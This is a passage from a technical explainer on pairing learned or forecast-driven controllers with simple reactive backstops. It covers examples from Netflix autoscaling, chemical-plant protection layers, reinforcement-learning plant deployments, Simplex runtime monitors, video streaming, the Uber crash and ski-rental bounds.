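Netflix still combines forecasts with reactive rules. The slide deck *Techniques Netflix Uses to Weather Significant Demand Shifts* (Lynch, 2025) describes how engineers raise each service's minimum size before an expected surge and lower it once the load has arrived. Ordinary autoscaling then removes the capacity the service no longer needs. If the projection was too low, autoscaling has to add the missing capacity.

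Better forecasts can reduce the damage from such an error, and so can a shorter lag, because the larger-of-two rule leaves a service short of capacity for the length of the lag. To shorten it, Netflix's engineers took measurements more often, scaled on requests per second as well as processor use, and made programs start faster. For the most important services, the time to recover from a tenfold jump in load fell from 8–15 minutes to 3–4 minutes. This improvement doesn't depend on whether the surge resembles past traffic.

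While new servers start, Netflix rejects less important requests so that essential ones still succeed. This *load shedding* is another reactive backstop, and it takes effect much sooner than adding servers because it needs no new capacity.

Lynch puts recovery time at 3 to 5 minutes for services that store no data of their own and 30 to 60 minutes for those that do, such as databases. If load rises by 50 requests a second each minute, a service that takes 4 minutes to recover needs spare capacity for 200 requests a second, while one that takes 45 minutes needs 2,250. An accurate forecast therefore helps a database far more than a web server, and a missed surge does it more harm.

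## How do process plants layer predictive control and emergency trips?

Process plants use predictive controllers for ordinary operation and fixed rules on separate equipment for emergencies. A missed surge in a chemical plant can overfill a tank of flammable liquid, which is more dangerous than a slow website. Engineers therefore build several layers of control and protection, and set the limits so that the emergency layers act only when ordinary control has failed.

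### Five layers around one tank

Suppose a closed tank can hold 100 cubic metres of solvent, so each cubic metre is 1% of its level. The tank is normally half full. One cubic metre flows in each minute, and the same amount flows out to a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. The timings in the table are illustrative.

| Layer | What it measures | What it does | How quickly it acts |
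|---|---|---|---|
| Basic feedback loop | Level | Adjusts the outlet valve | Every second |
| Model predictive control | Level, flows and expected deliveries | Changes the loop's target level | Every minute, planning hours ahead |
| Operator alarm | Level above 80% | Alerts a person, who stops the feed pump | Several minutes |
| Safety trip | Level above 90%, on a second sensor | Closes a separate inlet valve | 30 seconds |
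| Relief valve | Pressure | Releases liquid into a safe vessel | Almost at once |

The basic loop is a PI controller. If the level is above its target, the loop opens the outlet valve further.

*Model predictive control* (MPC), which Fugu also uses for planning, sets target levels for the next few hours to keep the process within its limits. Suppose a delivery will raise the inflow to 1.5 cubic metres a minute for 40 minutes, bringing in an extra 20 cubic metres. MPC can lower the level to 40% beforehand and let it rise to 60% during the delivery, so the column's supply hardly changes. If the MPC program stops, the basic loop keeps using the last target.

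MPC keeps the process within its limits only while its model of the process remains valid (Alhazmi, 2026, *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*). If the outlet valve sticks shut, no choice of target can stop the level from rising by one percentage point a minute. The level reaches the alarm after 30 minutes and the trip after 40. Without a trip, the tank would be full after 50.

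The operator of the example tank has ten minutes between the alarm and the trip. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, divides the response into detecting the problem, diagnosing it and acting. It recommends walking through the task with operators to find the minimum time, then adding an allowance for hesitation and poor communication. The gap between limits must cover the worst combination of filling rate and response time. If the filling rate rose to 1.5 cubic metres a minute, the operator would have only 6 minutes and 40 seconds, so a change in production can make an old alarm setting unsafe.

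The trip works without diagnosing the fault. At the normal inflow, the level rises another half percentage point while the inlet valve closes. If the trip fails and the feed pump keeps running, the tank fills and the pressure rises until it forces open the spring-loaded relief valve, which needs no electricity or software.

An unnecessary trip does much more harm than running an unnecessary server. Alhazmi notes that a shutdown loses production and that safety incidents are concentrated in shutdowns and restarts. Unlike a software circuit breaker, a trip shouldn't normally reset itself. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts self-resetting trips only with adequate justification.

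### Why the trip has its own sensor, logic and valve

Suppose a tank's level gauge sticks at 60% while the real level rises. The basic loop and MPC both receive a plausible reading, and an alarm or trip connected to the same gauge would not activate. A second sensor prevents this common-cause failure, and a difference between the two readings can reveal the fault before the tank is nearly full.

Separate trip logic protects against a software error that freezes the control computer, which would also freeze a trip program running on it. A second computer running identical software may not help. HSE warns that identical control processors that check each other are extremely vulnerable to shared faults, and it recommends using different technology and choosing simple solutions over complex ones.

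The trip also needs its own valve, because the tank may be overfilling due to a control valve that has jammed open. Even a working control valve may not shut off the flow completely. HSE notes that actuators, which carry out the physical action, are often the least reliable part of a trip. As a precaution, plants commonly hold the trip valve open with compressed air against a spring, so that it closes if the air or power fails.

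Under the fuel storage guidance, a protection layer counts only if it is effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, it must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, so a separate sensor with an alarm but no means of stopping the flow is only part of a layer. If two proposed layers share a sensor, an operator or a valve, the simplest form of the analysis counts them as one.

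### How often an untested trip fails

A plant may go years without needing a trip, and a stuck valve can go unnoticed all that time. Engineers therefore run *proof tests* to check that the sensor, logic and valve would work in an emergency. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains that the probability of an undetected dangerous fault keeps rising until a test reveals it.

Let λ be the rate at which such faults arise and T the time between tests. At a time t after the last test, the probability that the trip has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It therefore rises from zero to about λT over the interval, and the average is

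probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If λ is 0.02 a year, the trip develops one fault every 50 years on average. With a test every year, its average probability of failing on demand is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or one in 100. With a test every five years, the average is 0.02 × 5 ÷ 2 = 0.05, or one in 20, and the probability rises to almost one in ten just before each test.

Under the fuel storage guidance, a trip should meet at least safety integrity level 1, the lowest of four grades in the international standards. That grade covers average probabilities of failure from 0.01 up to 0.1, so a trip on either testing schedule would qualify, even though one is five times as likely to fail as the other.

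For a whole trip, engineers add the probabilities for the sensor, the logic and the valve. The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a valve with 0.016 dangerous faults a year and a full test only when the plant shuts down every four years. Its average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.032. A partial test, which moves the valve a little without stopping production, can detect faults that make up 0.009 of the 0.016. With a partial test every three months, the average falls to

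0.009 × 0.25 ÷ 2 + 0.007 × 4 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.015

Testing the same parts every hour would reduce it only to 0.014, because the full test that checks for the remaining faults would still happen only every four years. HSE chose these fault rates for illustration.

Plants must also test a trip much more often than they need it to act. If a new controller pushed the tank to its trip limit twice a year, an annual test would often find a fault only after the plant had already needed the trip.

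### Multiplying the layers

*Layer-of-protection analysis* (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen. It multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each protection layer fails.

HSE doesn't allow a plant to claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. That is about 0.09 a year, which the example rounds up to 0.1. HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to take the right action is also 0.1. With a trip tested every year, the tank overfills at a rate of

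0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or once in 10,000 years. If the relief valve fails on one demand in 100, the tank bursts once in a million years.

This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The next table shows how much the result depends on that assumption. In the last two rows, the initial fault is a stuck gauge, again at a rate of 0.1 a year.

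| Arrangement | Calculation | Tank overfills once in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent layers, trip tested every year | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| Independent layers, trip tested every five years | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 2,000 years |
| Alarm uses the stuck gauge | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| Alarm and trip both use the stuck gauge | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 10 years |

The third row is realistic, because the fuel storage guidance expects the high alarm to use the tank's ordinary gauge. The layers can also depend on the same person. HSE's laboratory, HSL (2016), warns that the operator who runs the process often also responds to its alarms, which makes it hard to show that the layers are independent. An operator who caused the problem by misreading the plant may misread the alarm too.

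Regulators limit how much protection a plant can claim from an alarm. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm meant to reduce risk by more than a factor of ten has to meet the standards for a safety trip, and the operator counts as part of the system.

In this calculation, a learned controller is a possible cause of the accident. If unfamiliar solvent mixtures made it lose control of the level once a year instead of once in ten years, the first row would change from 10,000 years to 1,000, even though the trip was as reliable as before.

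### Learned control in data centres and plants

HSE's general guidance on control systems, which dates from an earlier generation of technology, calls a learning system in direct control of a process "novel". Several companies have since put such systems into service, always with conventional control underneath.

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. The system collected readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discarded actions with uncertain predictions, chose among those that met the operators' safety limits and sent its choice to the data centre. The local control system checked the instructions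 against its own limits before carrying them out.

If the learned system violated a safety limit, control moved automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch the learned system off at any time and return to the site's ordinary rules. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some possible savings. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the data centres' past performance at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Because the comparison is with past performance, these figures don't show what better-tuned rules could have saved.

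The best-documented chemical plant using reinforcement learning is in Yokkaichi, Japan. Yokogawa (2022), a maker of industrial control systems, announced that reinforcement learning had controlled a distillation column there for 35 consecutive days. JSR, whose synthetic rubber business is now ENEOS Materials, owned the plant at the time. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant formally adopted the system after almost a year of testing.

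*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Engineers trained the learned controller in a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller began operating the valves directly only after that period, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

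During the 35 days, no operator had to take over and the column made no substandard product. Over the following year, outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, the raw material changed daily, and steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control. These changes in temperature and raw material were not a distribution shift if the simulator had included them. The column has now run this way for more than four years. This is good evidence that a learned controller can be dependable in a real plant, but not that it outperforms a tuned rule, because ENEOS chose a task that conventional controllers had not solved.

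Yokogawa (2025) reports a later, larger deployment at Fadhili, a Saudi gas plant owned by the oil company Aramco, where several learned controllers now run the acid gas removal process. As in Japan, engineers trained the controllers in a simulator and connected them to the existing control system, so that its safety functions still applied. In initial results, the process used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gas, and about 5% less electricity. The companies were still evaluating the system, and Yokogawa doesn't say what kind of control they used for comparison.

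Buildings offer a closer comparison. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes an earlier test in a commercial building, in which a form of MPC cut energy use by just over 50% and reinforcement learning cut it by 48%. The failures often came from practical faults such as communication errors, which would also interrupt a simple remote controller.

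### Tests under unfamiliar conditions

Few studies have measured how reinforcement learning compares with conventional control under disturbances absent from training. One is *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), which tests control of product concentration and liquid volume in a simulated reactor.

The study compares three controllers. The first is a neural network that chooses the heating and the inflow directly. The second is a PID controller with fixed settings, which the researchers tuned by computer search on the training targets. PID control is PI control with an added term for how fast the error is changing. The third is a hybrid in which a neural network adjusts the PID settings at every step and the PID formula calculates the action. Scores closer to zero are better.

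| Test | Network alone | Fixed PID | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three concentration targets below the training range | −2.08 | −1.77 | −1.33 |
| Target well above the training range | No result | −6.81 | −4.04 |
| Unmeasured change in the feed | −1.76 | No result | −1.38 |

In the first test, the hybrid did better than fixed PID, which did better than the network alone. The study calls the hybrid's advantage over PID marginal and suggests that the PID controller may have been tuned too closely to its training targets.

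The second test shows how unfamiliar conditions can make feedback control fail. More heat normally produces more of the product, but above a certain temperature a second reaction consumes the product faster. Corrections that used to reduce the error then increase it. Both fixed PID and the hybrid became unstable. The hybrid scored −2.07 after further training that included these conditions, so that score doesn't measure how it handles unfamiliar ones.

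The feed disturbance is less unusual than it seems, because the test concentration of 1.75 lies within the range of values used to train the network and the hybrid (1.5, 1.6 and 1.9). The test also has no PID result, so it can't show whether learning helped. The study covers one simulated reactor and doesn't include MPC.

Other recent comparisons mostly favour conventional control, though they don't test unfamiliar disturbances. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, found that reinforcement learning performed worse than an idealised form of MPC on simulated chemical processes. In *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025), MPC with built-in limits did best and a PID controller with three settings came close, while the learned controller took several days to tune. Much of MPC's advantage depends on an accurate model, and *To Learn or Not to Learn*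 (2026) discusses evidence that reinforcement learning overtakes MPC once the error in MPC's model passes a threshold.

Some researchers use learning to improve a conventional controller. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu and Hernandez (2026) used a learned agent to find good operating parameters, then gave them to a tuned PID controller. They report that the combination performed as well as the best learned agent and kept the reliability of PID.

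Alhazmi, of the Saudi chemical company SABIC, tested a different kind of learned controller on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The controller was a general-purpose language model with no training for this task. It could change the targets of the basic control loops or switch on protective functions that engineers had already designed, but it couldn't move valves directly.

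The plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs with only the basic loops, and in none with the engineered functions permanently on. These functions include override loops, simple reactive rules that reduce production as a measurement approaches its limit. The best-performing language models also avoided every trip, as did a fixed table of rules with the same information and options. The main model identified the cause in all 15 of the dangerous runs, compared with two for the rule table. It was also more cautious than the engineered control, with about 19% less raw material entering the reactor in those runs.

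Alhazmi chose disturbances that would trip the basic loops but not the engineered control, so the trip rate of 15 in 39 does not estimate how often real plants trip. Across four versions of the language-model controller, three of 156 runs ended in a trip. In one of those three, the basic loops would have handled the disturbance alone, but the model intervened repeatedly until a vessel drained to its low-level limit. An automatic safety check had passed each change, but it tested them one at a time and so missed their combined effect.

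## How does a system decide when the simple controller takes over?

A monitor can avoid failures like the one in Alhazmi's test by allowing an action only if a simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. This is the principle of the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment.

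*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture's three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system most of the time, although nobody has shown that it is safe. A much simpler safe controller can bring the system out of danger or halt it. A monitor decides which of the two controls the system.

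The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while recovery is still possible. Engineers therefore calculate that controller's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which it is certain to return the system to normal operation. A system can leave this region while still within its safety limits, and switching may then be too late.

### The last moment to brake

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), and the safe controller can only brake. After a switch, the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act, and the car then loses 5 metres a second of speed every second. With speed v, delay L and deceleration a,

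stopping distance = v × L + v² ÷ (2 × a)

The stopping distance is 20 × 0.5 + 400 ÷ 10 = 10 + 40 = 50 metres, so the monitor must switch to the simple controller at least 50 metres before a stationary obstacle.

| Distance to the obstacle at the switch | Speed on reaching it |
|---|---|
| 50 metres | 0 |
| 45 metres | 25 km/h |
| 40 metres | 36 km/h |
| 30 metres | 51 km/h |
| 10 metres | 72 km/h |

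The brakes work perfectly in every row. At this speed the car covers 5 metres in a quarter of a second, so switching controllers that late turns a safe stop into a collision at 25 km/h.

Switching to the simple controller early reduces performance. If the monitor brakes the car 100 metres before every obstacle, the car stops 50 metres short of it, and the learned controller can never steer around anything. In dense traffic, something is nearly always within 100 metres, so the car would hardly move.

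No single distance suits all conditions. At 10 metres a second the car needs only 15 metres to stop, and at 30 it needs 105. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, it needs 90 metres at the original speed. The monitor therefore has to measure speed as well as distance, and it has to assume how much grip the road gives. When a car meets ice for the first time, that assumption can be wrong, and the neural network can also lack training for those conditions.

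The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch at 52 metres. Monitors usually handle this by predicting the state at the next check and switching if that state would be outside the region of attraction.

### A switch that came too late

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The safe controller was a geometric rule that steers towards a point further along the path. For each version of the rule, a program took about 100 minutes to calculate the combinations of sideways and heading error from which the robot would recover.

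The researchers then injected faults into the main controller, such as reversing its steering in the simulations. Every 0.05 seconds the monitor predicted where the proposed action would take the robot, and it switched to the safe controller if that controller could not recover from there. The table gives the robot's largest distance from its path.

| Prediction time | Simulation with the monitor's own equations | Simulation with wheel slip, circular path | Real robot, circular paths |
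|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | Not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Predicting 0.05 seconds ahead was enough only when the robot behaved exactly as the equations assumed. The equations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, so the real robot was already beyond recovery when the monitor switched to a safe controller. The same safe controllers kept the robot within its limit once the monitor predicted far enough ahead. But the researchers found the right prediction time by experiment, so the mathematical proof for the idealised robot doesn't cover it.

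They also tried giving the monitor two safe controllers, one that can recover from more states and one that drives faster. In simulation, having both let the main controller stray slightly further on average before the monitor had to step in. On the real robot, with a prediction time of 0.5 seconds, each safe controller used alone kept the robot within the limit in every intervention, 86 across the two. With both available, the robot exceeded the limit in three of 43 interventions. Having two safe controllers to choose from made the backstop less reliable when the switch came only just in time.

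Finally, a neural network that had learned from a human driver drove the robot around an urban track three times, with a prediction time of 0.6 seconds. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, and the monitor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second. These results are encouraging, but three runs are too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

### Handing control back

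After a recovery, the monitor has to determine when to return control to the learned controller. If it uses the same limit for taking control away and giving it back, small measurement errors can make a robot near that limit switch back and forth between controllers. Engineers prevent this with *hysteresis*, which means using a separate limit for each switch. The basic threshold rule for the picture website had hysteresis, because it added a server above 70% processor use and removed one only below 40%. A monitor for the robot might switch to the simple controller at 60 centimetres off course and switch back at 20.

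Jäger and colleagues combine the sideways and heading errors into one number, V. The safe controller keeps control until

V ≤ α × c

where c marks the edge of a small region around the path, and α, between 0 and 1, shrinks that region further. Changing α from 1.0 to 0.8 had no systematic effect in their simulations. The small region already lay well inside the boundary at which the monitor takes over, so the two limits were far apart without any adjustment.

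Hysteresis stops rapid switching but doesn't repair the learned controller, so the robot will drift off course again if the fault is still present when the learned controller resumes control.

### Switching when the model is uncertain

A car's stopping distance can be calculated from a few measurements, but it is harder to tell which states a video stream can recover from, because the connection may slow down at any moment. Another approach is to switch to the simple controller when there are signs that the learned model is unreliable.

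Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Pensieve, the learned policy that did no better than a simple buffer rule on Puffer. Their system started with Pensieve and switched to a buffer rule when one of three signals crossed a threshold:

- **Unfamiliar input.** A statistical model learned the usual range of connection speeds, using their recent averages and variability. The system switched after three unfamiliar readings in a row.
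- **Disagreement about the action.** The researchers trained five copies of Pensieve that differed only in their random starting values. The signal measured how far their choices were from the group's average, after discarding the two most extreme.
- **Disagreement about the outcome.** Five networks estimated the future reward from the current state, and the signal measured the spread of their estimates in the same way.

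For the two disagreement signals, the system switched to the simple controller when the signal's variance over the last five steps stayed above a limit for a set number of steps. This prevents a switch after one odd reading, but a large, steady disagreement would not cause a switch.

The tests used six sets of connection speeds, two from real mobile networks and four artificial. When training and test data came from the same set, Pensieve beat the buffer rule every time. The protected versions did better than the buffer rule but worse than Pensieve, because they sometimes switched unnecessarily. The researchers had adjusted the thresholds so that performance dropped equally with all three signals under familiar conditions, which made the comparison under unfamiliar conditions fair.

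In the 30 combinations where the training and test sets differed, Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the video quality at random. All three signals improved its average, median and worst results. The signal based on unfamiliar input gave the best average and the best worst case, while the one based on disagreement about the outcome gave the highest single score. With the signal based on disagreement about the action, the average was still worse than random choice.

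Rotman and colleagues suggest that this failure occurs because two copies of Pensieve can learn different but equally good policies, so they disagree even on familiar networks. The threshold then has to be high to avoid constant false alarms, which makes it miss real trouble. The signal with the best average results also took the least time to train, less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each extra copy of Pensieve.

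A switch like this is worthwhile only if familiar conditions are common enough. Suppose the protected version scores 10 points more than the buffer rule on familiar networks but 20 points less on unfamiliar ones, because it uses Pensieve until the signal triggers. An operator would then do better with the buffer rule alone if more than a third of sessions were unfamiliar. The experiment used emulated networks and did not involve real viewers.

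### Unfamiliar or harmful?

Unfamiliar conditions are not always harmful, so a novelty detector can trigger needless switches to the simple controller. Zhang (2026) examined this problem in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, using simulated electricity networks where a learned controller set the output of generators, batteries and other equipment.

Several neural networks each predicted a range of possible outcomes for the proposed action. The width of each range reflected ordinary randomness, such as clouds passing over solar panels, while differences between the networks' predictions reflected a lack of knowledge. Only these differences triggered the switch to the simple controller. If wide ranges had also triggered it, the system would have handed over control on any day with changeable weather, even if the learned controller had been trained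 on thousands of such days.

Zhang compared this disagreement with four standard measures of novelty. All five measures distinguished familiar from unfamiliar episodes about equally well, but they differed greatly in how well they ranked episodes by harm to performance. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation, disagreement scored 0.61 for lost reward. The novelty measures scored between −0.22 and −0.16, so episodes with higher novelty were, if anything, slightly less harmful.

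In the video experiment, by contrast, unfamiliar input was the best signal on average. The detector there tracked connection speed, the quantity that matters most to a video player, whereas an electricity network has hundreds of readings, and many can be unusual without affecting the right decision. The best signal probably has to be found separately for each system.

To set the threshold, Zhang collected states in which the learned controller did badly and chose a level that would catch 90% of them. In new tests, the fallback took over in 75.8% of episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from broken network limits in the critical cases. With a threshold set to catch 80%, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of that excess cost.

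The fallback handled most episodes in both versions, so much of the improvement was due to it. It was an optimisation program that used a model of the whole network to find the lowest-cost action within the limits for the next step. A much simpler fallback, such as a threshold rule, might have removed much less of the cost, even with the same switching signal.

### Checking data, predictions and results

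The third kind of signal is the measured result. MongoDB's prototype used this kind of signal when it withheld forecasts after recent errors. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework, developed by Microsoft and university researchers, for small learned programs that manage individual cloud servers. The framework combines a check on results with several earlier checks.

One of these programs decides every second whether to run a customer's processors faster than normal. Faster processors help with heavy calculation, but they waste power when the work is waiting for a disk. The program has four safeguards:

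- It discards readings outside the physically possible range.
- It compares the reward from faster running with the reward expected at normal speed. If faster running hasn't paid off over the last ten seconds, it ignores the model's choices and uses normal speed.
- If no fresh prediction arrives within five seconds, it returns to normal speed.
- It measures the share of processor cycles that do useful work. If this stays low, it turns off faster running, whatever the model predicts.

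The model keeps learning while the second safeguard is active, so it can regain control when its choices improve. The component that carries out actions runs separately from the model, so it can still restore normal speed if the server is too busy to run the model.

The researchers injected a fault for each of the first three safeguards.

| Injected fault | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
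|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings are impossible | Performance falls 17% | No loss |
| The model always chooses the highest speed for disk-bound work | Power use rises 268% | Power use rises 18% |
| The model stalls for 30 seconds just as the work ends | Power use rises 36% | Power use rises 3% |

These are large improvements, but each safeguard was tested only on the kind of fault it was designed to catch. A range check removes impossible readings but would accept those from a meter that reported half the true value. The tests also ran on a single server.

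A second program lends a customer's idle processor cores to other work. Its data check discards any period in which the customer used every available core, because the readings can't show whether the customer needed more. The Kubernetes formula had the same problem when processor use reached 100%. Without the check, the model learned to predict too little demand, and the customer's slowest responses took up to 40% longer, compared with well below 10% longer with the check.

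A check on results can act only after harm has begun. Wang and colleagues showed this with a program that decides which data to keep in a server's fast memory. They gave it a workload that was hard to learn because it kept stopping and starting. Without safeguards, the program met its performance goal 66% of the time. A check on results alone corrected brief failures quickly, but took several minutes to correct a longer one because the program's model kept making bad predictions. Adding a check on the model's accuracy prevented the longer failure, and with all safeguards the program met its goal 90% of the time.

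A server can use measured results as a last check for problems that its other monitors missed, because a delay of a few seconds is acceptable when the harm is wasted electricity. In a car, the measured result would be a collision, so the monitor has to act on the car's physical state.

### Changing only the unsafe action

A monitor can take over partially. REGUARD's threshold rules, for example, override a learned controller only in the conditions they describe. *SafeSABR* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to video over Starlink, a satellite internet service whose speed can fall abruptly when a receiver changes satellites.

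A learned policy requests a version of the next chunk. A separate forecaster then gives a cautious estimate of the connection speed, and a safety check allows the request only if

chunk size ÷ cautious speed ≤ buffer − margin

Suppose the buffer holds 12 seconds of video, the margin is 2 seconds and the cautious estimate of download speed is 40 megabits a second. The policy requests a four-second chunk at 120 megabits a second. That chunk is 480 megabits and would take 12 seconds to download, which is longer than the 10 seconds left after subtracting the margin. The next version down, at 60 megabits a second, would take 6 seconds, so the player fetches that one. If every version would take too long, the player fetches the smallest.

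The table compares SafeSABR with other methods on recorded Starlink speeds. A severe session has more than 10 seconds of total stalling. The overall score rewards picture quality and subtracts points for stalls and sudden changes.

| Method | Severe sessions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| BOLA, a simple buffer rule | 2.5% | 4,109 |
| RobustMPC, a cautious hand-written planner | 3.8% | 4,568 |
| SafeSABR | 7.2% | 4,631 |
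| SafeSABR without the safety check | 17.3% | 4,684 |
| SABR, a learned policy without special protection | 22.8% | 4,715 |
| Pensieve | 35.0% | 4,645 |

The safety check changed only 4.3% of the chunks but more than halved the share of severe sessions. The rest of the improvement over SABR came from training that penalised the worst stalls more heavily. On one difficult recording, the check cut stalling from 31 seconds to 3 and nearly doubled the overall score, because a long stall lowers the score far more than a few sharper chunks raise it.

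RobustMPC, the hand-written planner, is a strong rival to SafeSABR, which Xie and colleagues present as a good compromise between quality and safety. RobustMPC scored only 1.4% less than SafeSABR and had about half as many severe sessions. An operator who cares most about avoiding long stalls would have little reason to choose the learned system. BOLA was safer still, but its score was 11% below SafeSABR's.

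The check is also less cautious than it sounds, because its supposedly safe speed was higher than the actual speed 69.3% of the time in the slowest 30% of samples. The forecaster learned from the same kind of recordings as the policy, so an unfamiliar drop in speed could mislead both. On the recordings with the most satellite changes, 12.5% of SafeSABR's sessions were severe, compared with 4.8% on the others.

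*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gentler override for self-driving cars. In an earlier design, a simple obstacle detector could only bring the car to a full stop when the learned software missed something. In the new design, the safety layer first tells the learned software which limit its plan would break and requests another. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it; otherwise, the safety layer takes over.

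The car can then steer around an obstacle instead of always stopping, but making a second plan takes time. If it takes 0.2 seconds, a car at 20 metres a second travels another 4 metres, so the monitor in the braking example would have to reject the first plan at 54 metres. Bansal and colleagues prove that the final action is always safe, but their proof assumes that the state doesn't change during the exchange, so a real car has to include the extra time in its safety margin.

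The detector's range also limits the car's speed. The detector uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and it is guaranteed to detect low obstacles only at short range. If that range is 30 metres, the car in the braking example can't safely exceed 15 metres a second, however good its learned software is.

### Two systems, one set of brakes

Designers must also decide which controller's command the brakes follow when both send one. In March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) 2019 report, it was disabled whenever Uber's software controlled the car.

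Uber and Volvo gave Uber's experimental system sole authority instead of resolving two conflicts between it and Volvo's system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to set priorities if both systems sent it braking commands.

Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second, so it was then around 110 metres away, more than twice the stopping distance in the braking example. But the software kept changing its classification of her and did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for another second, which Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. The human operator was the only remaining backstop, and the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's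 distraction by her phone.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system active, varying Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and slowed below 10 miles an hour before impact in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product, and a simulation can't establish what would have happened that night. Still, the results suggest that the disabled system would probably have prevented the death.

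Volvo's system was more complex than a simple threshold. It had its own radar, camera and pedestrian-recognition software, so it did not depend on Uber's classification of what was ahead. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radar and kept Volvo's emergency braking active while Uber's software was driving.

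## What can be guaranteed when the prediction is wrong?

For some decisions, a simple rule can limit the harm a wrong forecast can do, however wrong the forecast is. Researchers study such rules under the name *algorithms with predictions*. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar, 2018), an influential early paper, proves limits that don't depend on training data, so distribution shift can't invalidate them. These limits are usually weaker than the one an operator could guarantee without a forecast.

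### When to switch off an idle server

Suppose one of the picture website's servers has run out of work. Keeping it on costs 1 a minute and restarting it costs b = 10. The server will be idle until new work arrives, but nobody knows when that will be. An operator who knew the idle period would last x minutes would leave the server on if x were below 10 and otherwise switch it off at once. The lowest possible cost is therefore the smaller of x and 10.

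*Learning-Augmented Dynamic Power Management with Multiple States via New Ski Rental Bounds* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is essentially the *ski rental* problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b.

Suppose an idle server costs 1 per minute to run and 10 to restart. A simple rule is to switch it off after 10 idle minutes. If work arrives sooner, after x minutes, the operator pays x, the lowest possible cost. Otherwise, the operator pays 10 for running the server and 10 for restarting it, a total of 20, while switching it off immediately would have cost 10. The rule therefore never costs more than twice the lowest possible amount.

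No other fixed waiting time T has a better guarantee. The worst moment for work to arrive is just after the switch-off, when the total cost is T + 10. The lowest possible cost was T if T is below 10, and 10 if T is above 10. In both cases, T + 10 is more than twice the lowest possible cost.

### Trusting the forecast completely

Suppose the operator also has a learned forecast of how long the server will be idle. If the operator trusts it completely, they switch the server off at once when the forecast is 10 minutes or more, and otherwise leave it on until work arrives. If the forecast is right, this gives the lowest possible cost.

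If the forecast is 5 minutes and the server stays idle for 1,000, the operator pays 1,000 instead of 10. The ratio between these costs grows without limit as the idle period gets longer. If the operator makes the opposite mistake, switching off at once when work arrives six seconds later, the cost is 10 instead of 0.1, and this ratio also grows without limit as the work arrives sooner.

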